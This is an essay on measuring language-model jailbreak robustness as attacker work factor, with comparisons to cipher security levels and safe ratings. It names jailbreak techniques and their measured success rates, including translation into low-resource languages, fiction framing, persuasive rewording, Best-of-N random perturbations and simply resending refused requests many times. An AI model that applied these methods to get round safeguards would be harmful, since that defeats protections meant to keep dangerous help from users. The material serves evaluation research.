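# Stating language model jailbreak robustness as attacker work factor

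## What a jailbreak success rate leaves out

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its safeguards should block, such as instructions for building a weapon. Companies, academic groups and government institutes that test models against jailbreaks usually report one percentage, the share of harmful requests on which the attack worked. The alternative is to state the resources an attacker needs to reach a chosen percentage. Security engineers call this quantity a work factor, and cryptographers have long rated ciphers by it. For a language model, it might be measured in attempts, computing, money or hours of a skilled person's time.

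Safeguards come in layers. The innermost is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. The developer can also add an input filter, often a smaller model that reads the user's message and blocks it if it looks dangerous, and an output filter that checks the answer before the user sees it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts defences into six such stages, including rewriting the user's message and intervening in the model's computation while it writes. Some companies also try to detect and ban malicious users, according to the 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

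A judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, then determines whether an answer counts as harmful help. The tester sets a query budget, the number of attempts the attacker may make on one request. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests on which at least one attempt within the budget satisfied the judge. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), the rate counts the attacker's goals and not the individual attacks. With 100 requests and 50 attempts at each, an attack can fail on 4,900 of its 5,000 attempts and still score 100%.

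*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what ASR leaves out with two models that receive the same harmful request. One complies at once, while the other resists nine attempts and complies on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, both models have an ASR of 100%, though the second took ten times as many attempts. With a budget of nine, the scores would be 100% and 0%, so how different the models look depends on the budget the tester chooses.

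Published comparisons have set success rates side by side even though the attacks were allowed different numbers of attempts. A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for its own method, which varies the settings that control how a model picks its words, against 31% for GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to append to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first figure allowed 392 responses per request and the second allowed one. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, the chance of at least one such answer in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. GCG's single response came after 500 steps of optimisation, so counting responses doesn't capture all of the difference in effort. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its output unusually random,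 and reached an ASR of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, with a somewhat different judge.

### The October 2026 study of comparability

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much the attack success rate changes when the models and requests stay the same but the procedure varies. They ran eight attacks against three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) on 50 harmful requests, and scored the results with three judges. The first judge, keyword matching, counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The third is a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which uses the StrongREJECT benchmark's written criteria to score whether the answer refuses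 and how specific and convincing it is.

| What the attacker did | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Framed requests as science fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Reworded requests persuasively (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
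| Repeated unmodified requests 100 times (Llama 2 only) | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under two of the judges and last under the third. The team read Vicuna's final answers and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping, which explains much of the disagreement. The classifier rates translation as far more successful than Qwen3-30B does, but science fiction as far less successful, so a consistent difference in strictness can't explain the disagreement.

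Next the study changed the number of attempts, using only Vicuna and the Qwen3-30B judge. In the main test, the science-fiction attack got one answer per request and scored 32%. A rewriting attack, which repeatedly rephrases the request, ran five separate searches of up to five rounds and scored 64%. When each attack could collect at most five answers, the science-fiction attack rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The budget may not explain the whole reversal, because the change also reduced rewriting from five starting points to one, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge.

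The last row of the table should worry developers most, because it suggests that a model that refuses a request once may still comply if asked repeatedly. When Llama 2 was asked once, it complied with none of the unmodified requests, according to all three judges. When it was asked 100 times, with no jailbreak and at the default randomness setting of Ollama, a common program for running models, it complied at least once with half of them, according to the strictest judge. One author read the answers informally and put the figure at about 42%.

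These exact percentages deserve little weight because the team ran each experiment once, did not check the Qwen3-30B judge against human labels, and used the same model to help steer two of the attacks it judged. But swings of 50 or 90 points are large enough to support the argument without precise measurement. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that testers define success explicitly, record response limits, stopping rules and calls to helper models, and validate the judge on several kinds of attack. They also recommend running unmodified requests at the same budget as the attack, to show what repetition alone achieves, and plotting success against budget instead of reporting a rate at one budget. They are wary of reducing everything to one indicator, because a single figure can hide what each ingredient contributed. The same objection applies to a work factor unless the tester publishes the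 curve it comes from.

### Defining the work factor

The IADC Lexicon's *Work Factor* entry, adapted from a US government glossary, defines work factor as an estimate of the effort or time an adversary "with specified expertise and resources" needs to overcome a protective measure. An estimate for a specialist with a cluster of processors therefore does not apply to a novice with a laptop.

For a language model, take one attack A and a target success rate p, say 50%. Write ASR_A(c) for the share of requests that A breaks when the attacker's expected spending per request is c. The work factor of that attack is the smallest spending that reaches the target:

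W_A(p) = min { c : ASR_A(c) ≥ p }

If no amount of spending reaches p, W_A(p) is infinite. The cost is an expected one because most attacks involve chance, and it includes money or attempts spent on requests that never gave way. Ehghaghi and colleagues define nearly the same thing for one attack at a time, with cost counted in computing operations and p set at 50%. For a set S of attacks, the attacker picks the cheapest:

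W_S(p) = min { W_A(p) : A in S }

In the two-model example, the work factor at 100% is one attempt for the first model and ten for the second. If someone finds another attack that breaks the second model on the third attempt, that model's work factor drops to three. If the new attack needed thirty attempts, the work factor would stay at ten, because the attacker could keep using the old attack. Adding an attack to the set therefore never raises W_S(p).

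The true work factor W(p) is the minimum over every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of. The attacks in any test are a subset of these, so W(p) ≤ W_S(p). A measured work factor is therefore an upper bound on the work an attacker needs, while a defender would much rather have a lower bound. Combining two attacks also creates a third, which may take less work than either alone. For example, an attacker can try a quick trick on every request and run a longer search only where the trick fails.

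The bound also depends on the judge, and reporting a work factor instead of a success rate does not correct the judge's errors. A judge that mistakes refusals or nonsense for help ends the search too early and makes the model look easier to break than it is. More attempts give it more chances to make this mistake. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly passes 1% of harmless answers, with independent errors. After 50 attempts, it will have marked about 39.5% of requests as broken when none was. Missed successes make the model look harder to break than it is. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones, while three chat models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65%.

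*TRACE* (2026) includes cost in another way, dividing the average spending per request by the ASR to get the expected cost of one successful jailbreak. This figure suits an attacker who does not mind which requests succeed, but it can be the same for very different attacks. An attack that spends $1 per request and breaks a tenth of them costs $10 per success, as does one that spends $10 per request and breaks them all. If the first attack cannot break more requests at any level of spending, its work factor at 50% is infinite, while the second attack's is at most $10.

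*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) keeps the percentage but discounts successes that take more calls to the model. A success after K additional calls, out of a permitted N, scores 1 − 0.2 × (K/N)² instead of 1. With N set at nine, the two models in the example would score 1.0 and 0.8. Those scores separate the models, but a reader could not recover the factor of ten from them, whereas a work factor would keep the attacker's effort in its own units. The size of the penalty is also a free choice. In the paper's results for PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps revising the prompt, the discounted score is exactly four fifths of the attack success rate on all three models tested. The formula gives that result when every success bears the full penalty, so the discounted score adds no information there.

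Researchers measure attacker effort in four units. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses samples, tracking the share of requests still unbroken after N tries. Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps. A leaderboard by the research organisation FAR.AI uses dollars, and AISI reports hours of expert time.

### Which attacks, and when the test stopped

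The measured success rate can also depend heavily on whether the attacks are static or adaptive. A tester who sends the same 100 prepared prompts to every model is running a static attack. The attack is adaptive if the tester rewrites each prompt in response to the last refusal, or designs the prompts around a known filter. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a guard that keeps a fixed attack's success rate near zero but fails in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapts to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most of them at success rates above 90%, although the original evaluations of most had found rates near zero. A work factor from static attacks alone is still a valid upper bound on the work an attacker needs, but it may be far above the true value.

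A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's rankings, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as universal if its attack success rate (ASR) is above 75% in at least one domain. A fixed wrapper that extracts answers to 80 of 100 questions about explosives would qualify. An attacker does the work of finding a universal jailbreak once and can then reuse it until the developer patches it, whereas an attacker who relies on repeated sampling has to repeat the work for every request.

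Some tests end without a success. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models it ranked, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that none turned up below an estimated $14,000. Statisticians call such a result censored, as when a patient is still alive at the end of a medical trial and only a minimum survival time is known. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses methods from such trials to estimate the chance that the next strategy breaks a model that has resisted all the earlier ones. Infinite values can also be censored results. Ehghaghi and colleagues enter infinity for an attack that did not reach 50% within ten queries, though it might have done so with more.

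The $14,000 is a lower bound only on the cost of the search FAR.AI ran, a random search through combinations of known static techniques. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target, and an attack of that kind could be cheaper without contradicting the test results. No number of failed attacks establishes a lower bound on W(p) itself, which is what the defender wanted.

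## How ciphers, keys and safes are rated by the effort to break them

Nobody has proved a lower bound on the work needed to break the ciphers in everyday use. A cipher's rating, like W_S(p), is the least work required by any known attack. For some schemes, cryptographers can prove that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a well-studied mathematical problem. That helps, but they judge the problem's difficulty in the same way, by the best algorithm anyone has found.

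### What a security level counts

A scheme has a security level of n bits if the best known attack takes about 2^n operations. The benchmark is an ideal cipher with a random n-bit key, which can be attacked only by trying the 2^n possible keys one by one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the US government's civilian standards for cryptography. The 2020 edition of its *Recommendation for Key Management* defines one operation as a trial encryption followed by a comparison with the known answer. On average, the attacker finds the key about halfway through the search, after 2^(n−1) operations. At 128 bits that is 1.7 × 10^38 trials, which would take a machine testing a trillion keys a second about 5 × 10^18 years.

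Operations can be converted only roughly into money, but doing so gives a sense of scale. In a paper published in January 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin reported an attack on SHA-1, an old function for fingerprinting files, that took about 2^63.4 computations of the function. They rented 900 graphics cards for two months, for about $75,000. At the same price per operation, 2^128 operations would cost around $2 × 10^24, more than ten billion times the world's annual economic output.

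Many attacks succeed only some of the time, so a count of operations isn't enough. Micciancio and Walter (2018), in *On the bit security of cryptographic primitives*, gave a general definition meant to capture the idea that k-bit security is as hard to break as a brute-force search for a k-bit key. For problems in which the attacker searches for a secret, it comes down to the running time T and the probability of success ε:

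security level = min over attacks of log2(T/ε)

Suppose an attack on a 128-bit cipher takes 2^60 operations and recovers the key with probability 2^−40. The cipher's security level falls from 128 bits to log2(2^60 / 2^−40) = 100 bits. Brute force with the same 2^60 operations would succeed with probability 2^−68, so the attack is 2^28 times as likely to succeed, which accounts for the 28 lost bits.

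Stopping a brute-force search early does not change the security level. An attacker who guesses a single 128-bit key has T = 1 and ε = 2^−128, and one who tries half the keys has T = 2^127 and ε = 1/2. In both cases T/ε = 2^128, which is a level of 128 bits. A success rate measured at a fixed budget does change with the budget, as in the earlier example of the model that complied on the tenth attempt.

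T/ε is the expected work per broken key for an attacker who has many keys to choose from. *TRACE* computes the same ratio for jailbreaks, and here too the ratio can hide differences between targets. If the attack in the example always works on one key in 2^40, a class of weak keys, and never on the rest, the cipher's level is still 100 bits, but a weak key has only 60. Levels also refer to the work needed to break a single target, and for some schemes attacking several targets together takes less work per target. With the standard attack on elliptic-curve keys, a common type of public key, breaking m keys takes about √m times as much work as breaking one. Breaking a million keys therefore takes about a thousand times as much work as breaking one, or about a thousandth as much per key.

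The formula changes when the attacker only has to tell two things apart, such as which of two messages an encrypted text contains. A coin flip is right half the time, so only success above 1/2 counts. If the attacker's guess is right with probability (1 + δ)/2, Micciancio and Walter's definition in effect replaces ε with δ², because it takes about 1/δ² repetitions to distinguish a small bias from chance. An attack with T = 2^60 and δ = 2^−20 then gives a level of 100 bits, whereas dividing by δ would give 80. Although cryptographers had a precise unit, they took decades to write down a general rule for combining effort with partial success, and they have since argued over this definition. *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage* (2022) proposes another and constructs artificial cases in which the 2018 one is ill-defined. *Bit Security* (Micciancio and Schultz-Wu, 2024) works out how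 the competing versions relate.

### How NIST assigns the levels

AES is the most widely used cipher in which sender and receiver share one secret key. Its smallest version, AES-128, has a 128-bit key. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published an attack on it that takes 2^126.1 operations, about a quarter of the work of trying every key, and later refinements have barely changed that figure. By that count, AES-128 has a security level of about 126 bits. NIST lists it at 128, but the difference has no practical importance. The operation count also leaves out the data the attack needs. The holder of the key must process 2^88 blocks chosen by the attacker, about 5 × 10^27 bytes, so a real attacker would do better to try every key.

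Cryptanalysts also attack deliberately weakened versions of a cipher to see how much security margin it has. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers report how many rounds they can break faster than by brute force. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack of this type, found with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. The attack does not affect the full cipher.

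An RSA public key contains a very large number, and anyone who can factor it into its two primes can recover the private key. Factoring is far quicker than trying keys, so an RSA key has to be much longer than an AES key to give the same protection. NIST estimates that a 3,072-bit RSA key takes about as much work to break as a 128-bit AES key. The table lists these equivalences, along with the minimum strengths set for federal agencies in CMVP (2006), a transition plan from the US programme that certifies cryptographic products.

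| Security level | Shared-key cipher | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key | Federal minimum under the 2006 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits or less | Two-key triple DES | 1,024 bits | 160–223 bits | Through 2010 |
| 112 bits | Three-key triple DES | 2,048 bits | 224–255 bits | 2011 through 2030 |
| 128 bits | AES-128 | 3,072 bits | 256–383 bits | After 2030 |
| 192 bits | AES-192 | 7,680 bits | 384–511 bits | – |
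| 256 bits | AES-256 | 15,360 bits | 512 bits or more | – |

For a shared-key cipher, each extra key bit doubles the attacker's search and adds almost no work for the defender. AES-256 uses fourteen rounds where AES-128 uses ten, so encryption takes roughly 40% more work, while the brute-force search becomes 2^128 times longer. The defender's work grows more with RSA. Going from 128 to 256 bits of security makes the key five times as long, and with textbook arithmetic the private-key calculation takes about 125 times the work. The attacker's work still grows far faster, so a defender who is worried about a rating can usually raise it by using a longer key.

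When NIST estimates security levels, it also assumes that users generate keys with enough randomness and handle them by the rules, though it notes that they often don't. The weakest part of a system sets the level of the whole, so a 256-bit key sent encrypted under AES-128 gives 128 bits of protection.

By late 2025 NIST had doubts about using a single number to compare different types of algorithm. Its draft of the next edition of *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) attributes these doubts to advances in attacks and the prospect of quantum computers. RSA-3072 and AES-128 both have 128 bits of security against an ordinary computer, but a large quantum computer could break RSA with relatively few resources and would have much less effect on AES. For newer schemes the draft therefore uses five categories defined by reference attacks. A category 1 scheme, for instance, should take at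 least as many resources to break as a key search on AES-128, considering both classical and quantum computers.

### How ratings have fallen

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 with a 56-bit key, which has about 7.2 × 10^16 possible values. That year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a DES-cracking machine for less than $250,000. It tested around 90 billion keys a second and won a public challenge after 56 hours. Trying every key would have taken about nine days.

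The machine exploited no flaw in DES. The expected number of trials was the same as in 1977, and only the price of each trial had fallen. This kind of decline is fairly predictable, and the 2006 federal schedule allowed for it by raising the minimum level over time. A rating in dollars therefore goes out of date even if nobody finds a better attack, which is the only thing that changes a rating in operations.

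The discovery of a better attack can lower a rating much more abruptly. SIKE was a scheme for agreeing on a secret key, designed to resist quantum computers. In July 2022, NIST kept it in its competition for new standards as a candidate for further study. Before the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had posted an attack that recovered a key for SIKE's smallest proposed setting in about 62 minutes on one processor core. The designers had aimed that setting at the level of AES-128, but an hour on a 2.6 GHz core is roughly 2^43 clock cycles. The attack used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, and cryptographers had known of the mathematical problem behind SIKE since 2011. Larger keys did not make the scheme secure, because the attack's running time grew only slowly with key size. The setting meant to match AES-256 took less than a day to break.

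HAWK, a digital signature scheme, lost less security. Anthropic announced in July 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found a faster way to recover its keys. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimated work fell from 2^64 to 2^38 for HAWK-256, a small version, from 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512, and from 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024. The two larger versions remain impractical to break, but the earlier estimate for HAWK-512 was too high by a factor of about four trillion, even though cryptographers had been free to attack the scheme since 2022. The model took about 60 hours to develop and verify the result. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the public disclosure, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum, though Anthropic had shown them the attack in June.

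### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on problems related to two NIST standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both standards hide secrets in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The attack exploits the extra algebraic structure that these lattices have to make calculations faster.

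The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, assessed the attack the same day. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), CIRG estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations, though still far too many to be practical. A security level measures the effort required by the easiest known attack, so a harder attack leaves it unchanged.

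The importance of the result lies in how the cost grows. For a fixed number of structured components, each of size n, the attack takes n^O(log n) operations, which cryptographers call quasi-polynomial. Suppose, with invented constants, that an older attack costs 2^(n/2) and the new one n^(20·log2 n), or 2^(20·(log2 n)²):

- At n = 256, the older attack costs 2^128 and the new one 2^1280, so the level is 128 bits.
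- At n = 8,192, the older attack costs 2^4096 and the new one 2^3380, so the new attack sets the level.

With these constants, the two curves cross at about n = 6,400. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by using more components, so n stays below the range where the attack has an advantage. The danger is that someone will shrink the constants. CIRG considers it reasonable to expect improvements soon but leaves open whether they will make the standards easier to break.

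The responses differed mainly in how much they said about the future. NIST (2026) stated on 3 December that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, an explainer from the security firm Trail of Bits, advised users to change nothing for now but thought that cryptographers should reassess the standards' key strengths. Anthropic reported lower long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). None of these responses gave a new security level for ML-KEM or ML-DSA. A security level measures the effort required by the best known attack, so it does not change when people become less confident that no better attack will be found.

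CIRG treated unsuccessful searches as evidence. Anthropic had found no improved attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, and no improved quantum attack on the unstructured ones. The panel took these results, together with new proofs that support the unstructured schemes, as meaningful evidence of their strength. It also asked AI companies to report censored results with their budgets, meaning which systems had resisted attack and "how much effort they devoted to each".

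A published security level also may not reflect what some people already know. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but didn't name the algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, distinguishes these discoveries from the lattice papers and collects what outsiders have said about them. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken. Cryptographers call a system broken if any attack takes less work than the claimed level, so even if the report is accurate, it doesn't show how far below 128 bits the curve has fallen.

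NIST's dates have changed along with the threats. The 2020 edition of its recommendations kept 2030 as the last year for relying on 112-bit strength to protect new data. A later draft, reproduced by the energy-industry standards body NAESB, deprecated RSA at that strength after 2030 and disallowed it after 2035. In October 2026 NIST published the final transition report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). After 2035, it will disallow all public-key schemes that a quantum computer could break, as EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reported. Five weeks later, in the statement of 3 December, NIST promised a more aggressive timetable, according to Soghoian.

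### Safes: minutes of expert attack

Safes are rated by testing alone. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US testing organisation, rates a safe TL-15 if its technicians, working from the design drawings, fail to get through the door or front face in 15 minutes. They may use hand tools, portable electric tools, drills and devices that apply pressure. TL-30 allows 30 minutes and adds power saws and abrasive cutting wheels, and higher classes add cutting torches and explosives. The technicians succeed if they open the door or cut a hole of a stated size, which is six square inches for the TL classes. Only time when a tool is working on the safe counts, so pauses to plan or change a drill bit are excluded.

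A TL-15 safe's label states the attackers' expertise and equipment, the definition of success and the amount of effort. That effort is 15 minutes of attacks that failed, whereas a cipher's level measures the effort of an attack that would work, such as 2^126.1 for AES-128. The safe's rating is therefore a censored result, because the safe might have opened after 16 minutes or 60.

Buyers can still rely on the label because cutting through steel takes time, the testers know the usual ways in, and a burglar has to finish before the police arrive. A new tool could undermine the rating, as a new algorithm can undermine a cipher's, but the burglar would have to acquire the tool and bring it to the safe. A burglar who opens one safe also has to repeat the work on every other safe of the same model, unless the first burglary revealed a flaw in the lock.

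### Saltzer and Schroeder's objection, and a market as an answer

Applying such ratings to computers is an old idea. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles for secure systems and added two from physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. One was the work factor principle, under which designers compare the effort needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker.

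The work factor is sometimes easy to calculate. There are 26^4 = 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. If an attacker has to type each guess at a terminal, four letters may be enough, since trying them all at ten seconds a guess would take about 53 days. A computer that tests a million guesses a second would finish in under half a second. The password mechanism is the same in both cases, so the difference in work factor comes entirely from how fast the attacker can guess.

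Saltzer and Schroeder objected that many protection mechanisms don't permit this calculation, because no systematic attack on them exists. If a program checks permissions correctly, trying harder accomplishes nothing. The attacker has to wait for the hardware to fail or look for a mistake in the program, and they thought it very difficult to estimate reliably how long either would take. Unlike the number of possible passwords, the length of a search for mistakes isn't known in advance, and the next person to look may find one in an afternoon. The same difficulty arises in cryptography, as it did with SIKE, whenever the best attack is an idea that nobody has had yet. The search for jailbreaks is at least partly like this.

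In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's strength by its cost to break, using the market price of a new vulnerability as evidence of what it costs to find one. A software company could offer a reward for the first new flaw and keep raising it until someone came forward. Suppose the reward starts at $10,000, rises by $1,000 a week, and is claimed at $60,000. The sale shows that $60,000 is enough to obtain a flaw. Nobody sold one at $59,000, which suggests that a smaller reward would not have been enough, at least for people who knew of the offer and were willing to sell to the company.

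This improves on a safe test because it ends in a success and draws on whoever is best at finding flaws instead of a fixed team. It also includes the cost of failed searches, since people who expect to fail often will want a larger reward before they start. The lower figure is weaker because someone who can earn more from criminals or a government won't sell to the company, and someone who already has a flaw may hold out for a higher price if they think no rival is close. The price also depends on how many people are looking.

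Challenges to break SIKE came close to testing the idea, though with fixed rewards. In 2021 Microsoft offered $5,000 and $50,000 for breaking two reduced versions of SIKE. Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto solved the smaller one that year with a well-understood search that took just under ten years of processor-core time and 256 terabytes of storage. The $50,000 reward went unclaimed for about a year, which a buyer might reasonably have taken as a sign that breaking even that reduced version cost more than $50,000. Castryck and Decru's program then solved the smaller challenge in about four minutes and the larger one in six.

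## Number of attempts: success curves under repeated sampling

Attempts are the closest of the four units to a cryptographer's trial keys, because the attacker repeats one easy step until it works. A cryptographer can calculate the chance of success in advance from the key length, but testers have to measure it for a jailbreak, and it varies greatly from one harmful request to another.

The simplest attack based on repetition is Best-of-N sampling. The attacker makes small random changes to a request, such as altering capitalization or swapping letters, and sends each version to the model. The attack ends at the first harmful answer or after N attempts.

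### The basic curve

Suppose one attempt on request b succeeds with probability p_b. If attempts are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − p_b)^N, so the ASR at a budget of N is:

ASR(N) = average over b of [1 − (1 − p_b)^N]

The query budget an attacker needs is the smallest N at which the probability of at least one success in N attempts reaches the target. The attacker uses fewer queries on average, because they stop at the first success.

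The formula holds only if each attempt is an independent draw. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that attempts can differ only through random changes to the prompt or randomness in the model or its defences. If an attacker sends the same prompt 100 times to a model that always answers it the same way, the 100 attempts amount to one. The paper recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by N. The median ratio in its main tests was between 0.97 and 1.00. The formula also doesn't apply to attacks that learn from earlier refusals, because their chance of success changes between attempts.

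Requests with very small p_b determine the curve at large N. For example, in a hypothetical set of 100 requests, an attempt works 10% of the time on 90 of them, 0.1% of the time on nine, and 0.001% of the time on the last one.

| Attempts per request | ASR | Unbroken, of the 90 easy | Unbroken, of the 9 harder | Chance the hardest is unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 81 | 9.0 | 100% |
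| 100 | 90.9% | 0 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 0 | 3.3 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 99.1% | 0 | 0 | 90% |

The first 100 attempts break nearly all the easy requests, so further increases in the attack success rate (ASR) depend on the ten harder ones. Calculating ASR from the mean success probability makes the model look much weaker than it is. The mean is about 9%, and if every request had that probability, 100 attempts would give an ASR of 99.99% instead of 90.9%.

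As a rule of thumb, the requests still unbroken after N attempts are those with p_b below about 1/N. To predict ASR at 10,000 attempts, a tester needs to know how many requests have p_b below 1/10,000. A hundred attempts per request can't measure that directly, because a request with p_b of 1/1,000 and one with p_b of 1/100,000 will both usually produce 100 failures.

### The power law of 2024

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured the curve up to 10,000 attempts. They used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to attack eight text models and defended systems. People checked every answer that the judge flagged as harmful. The ASR at 10,000 attempts was 89% for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about half or more for all eight. A single unmodified request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time. The conference version reports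 that the attack also works on OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

Both the repetition and the random changes raised the success rate. On the three models Hughes and colleagues compared, 500 attempts with randomly changed text gave success rates 3.5 to 22 times those from resending the plain request 500 times. The changes seem to help by adding variety, since no particular change works reliably. When the team resent a prompt that had succeeded, it produced a harmful answer again only about 20% of the time.

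For most models the measurements lay near a straight line when the team plotted the logarithm of −log(ASR) against the logarithm of N. That line is a power law:

−log ASR(N) = a × N^(−b)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ASR was 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. A curve of this form through those two points has b ≈ 0.28. It reaches 50% at about 250 attempts, which is within the tested range, so a work factor at 50% would be supported by data. It reaches 95% only at about 3 million attempts, some 300 times the largest budget tested, so a work factor at that level would depend almost entirely on the choice of curve.

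Hughes and colleagues tested shorter extrapolations. Curves fitted to 1,000 attempts predicted the text success rates at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but the predictions were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

The average over requests follows a power law even though the formula for a single request is exponential. If p_b is 1%, every additional 100 attempts cut the chance that the request is still unbroken by about 63%, which is far faster than any power law at large N. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the average behaves differently. It confirms that individual requests do behave exponentially, then proves that the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the share of requests with p_b below some small value x shrinks in proportion to x^b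 as x approaches zero. With b = 0.28, each tenfold cut in x leaves about half as many requests. As N grows, the attack breaks the easier requests, but enough harder ones always remain to slow the average decline.

Llama 3 8B was an exception in the 2024 data because its ASR rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this happened because the attack could break every request within the budget, so the set had no tail of extremely hard requests to slow the curve.

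### Three assumptions about the hardest requests

In 2026 three groups proposed different curves. The curves differ because the groups disagree about how many requests have a very small p_b, the range with the least data.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that the probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Near zero it has the shape that Schaeffer's theorem requires. For large N, the share of requests still unbroken is therefore a power law:

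1 − ASR(N) ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractional numbers. In practice the team makes n attempts on every request and uses the number of successes on each to estimate α. It then starts from the success rate measured at n and extends the curve:

ASR(N) = 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

The experiments covered all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with a mean error of 1.66 points. The usual shortcut, which treats the observed fraction of successes as the true p_b, had a mean error of 12.04 points. The shortcut fails because it assigns a success probability of zero to any request for which all 100 attempts failed.

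Nine of the 12 forecasts by Feng and colleagues were too low, two were too high, and one was exact. The 12 aren't independent, since some pairs cover the same attack on the same model and differ only in the judge. Still, forecasts would be too low if the true curve climbed faster than a power law, and the 2024 forecasts erred in the same direction.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, proposed a curve that does climb faster when the attack is strong. They compared plain requests with requests that carried an added string designed to weaken the model's refusals, and sampled many responses to each. For plain requests they found a power law. With the added strings, the share of requests still unbroken gained an exponential factor:

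1 − ASR(N) ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

μ is a floor under p_b. Without a strong attack, some requests can be almost perfectly safe, so μ is zero and the power law remains. A strong attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of producing harm, so the share of requests that have not yet produced harm falls exponentially with repeated attempts. To explain how the floor could arise, the three authors used a model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which the added string acts like a magnetic field that pulls the language model's output towards unsafe answers.

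The change depends on both N and how strong the attack is relative to the model. Under attack, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed clearly from the power law, while a stronger model, listed as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to it. According to the abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, the main trends held for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, two ways of producing the strings, and two sets of requests.

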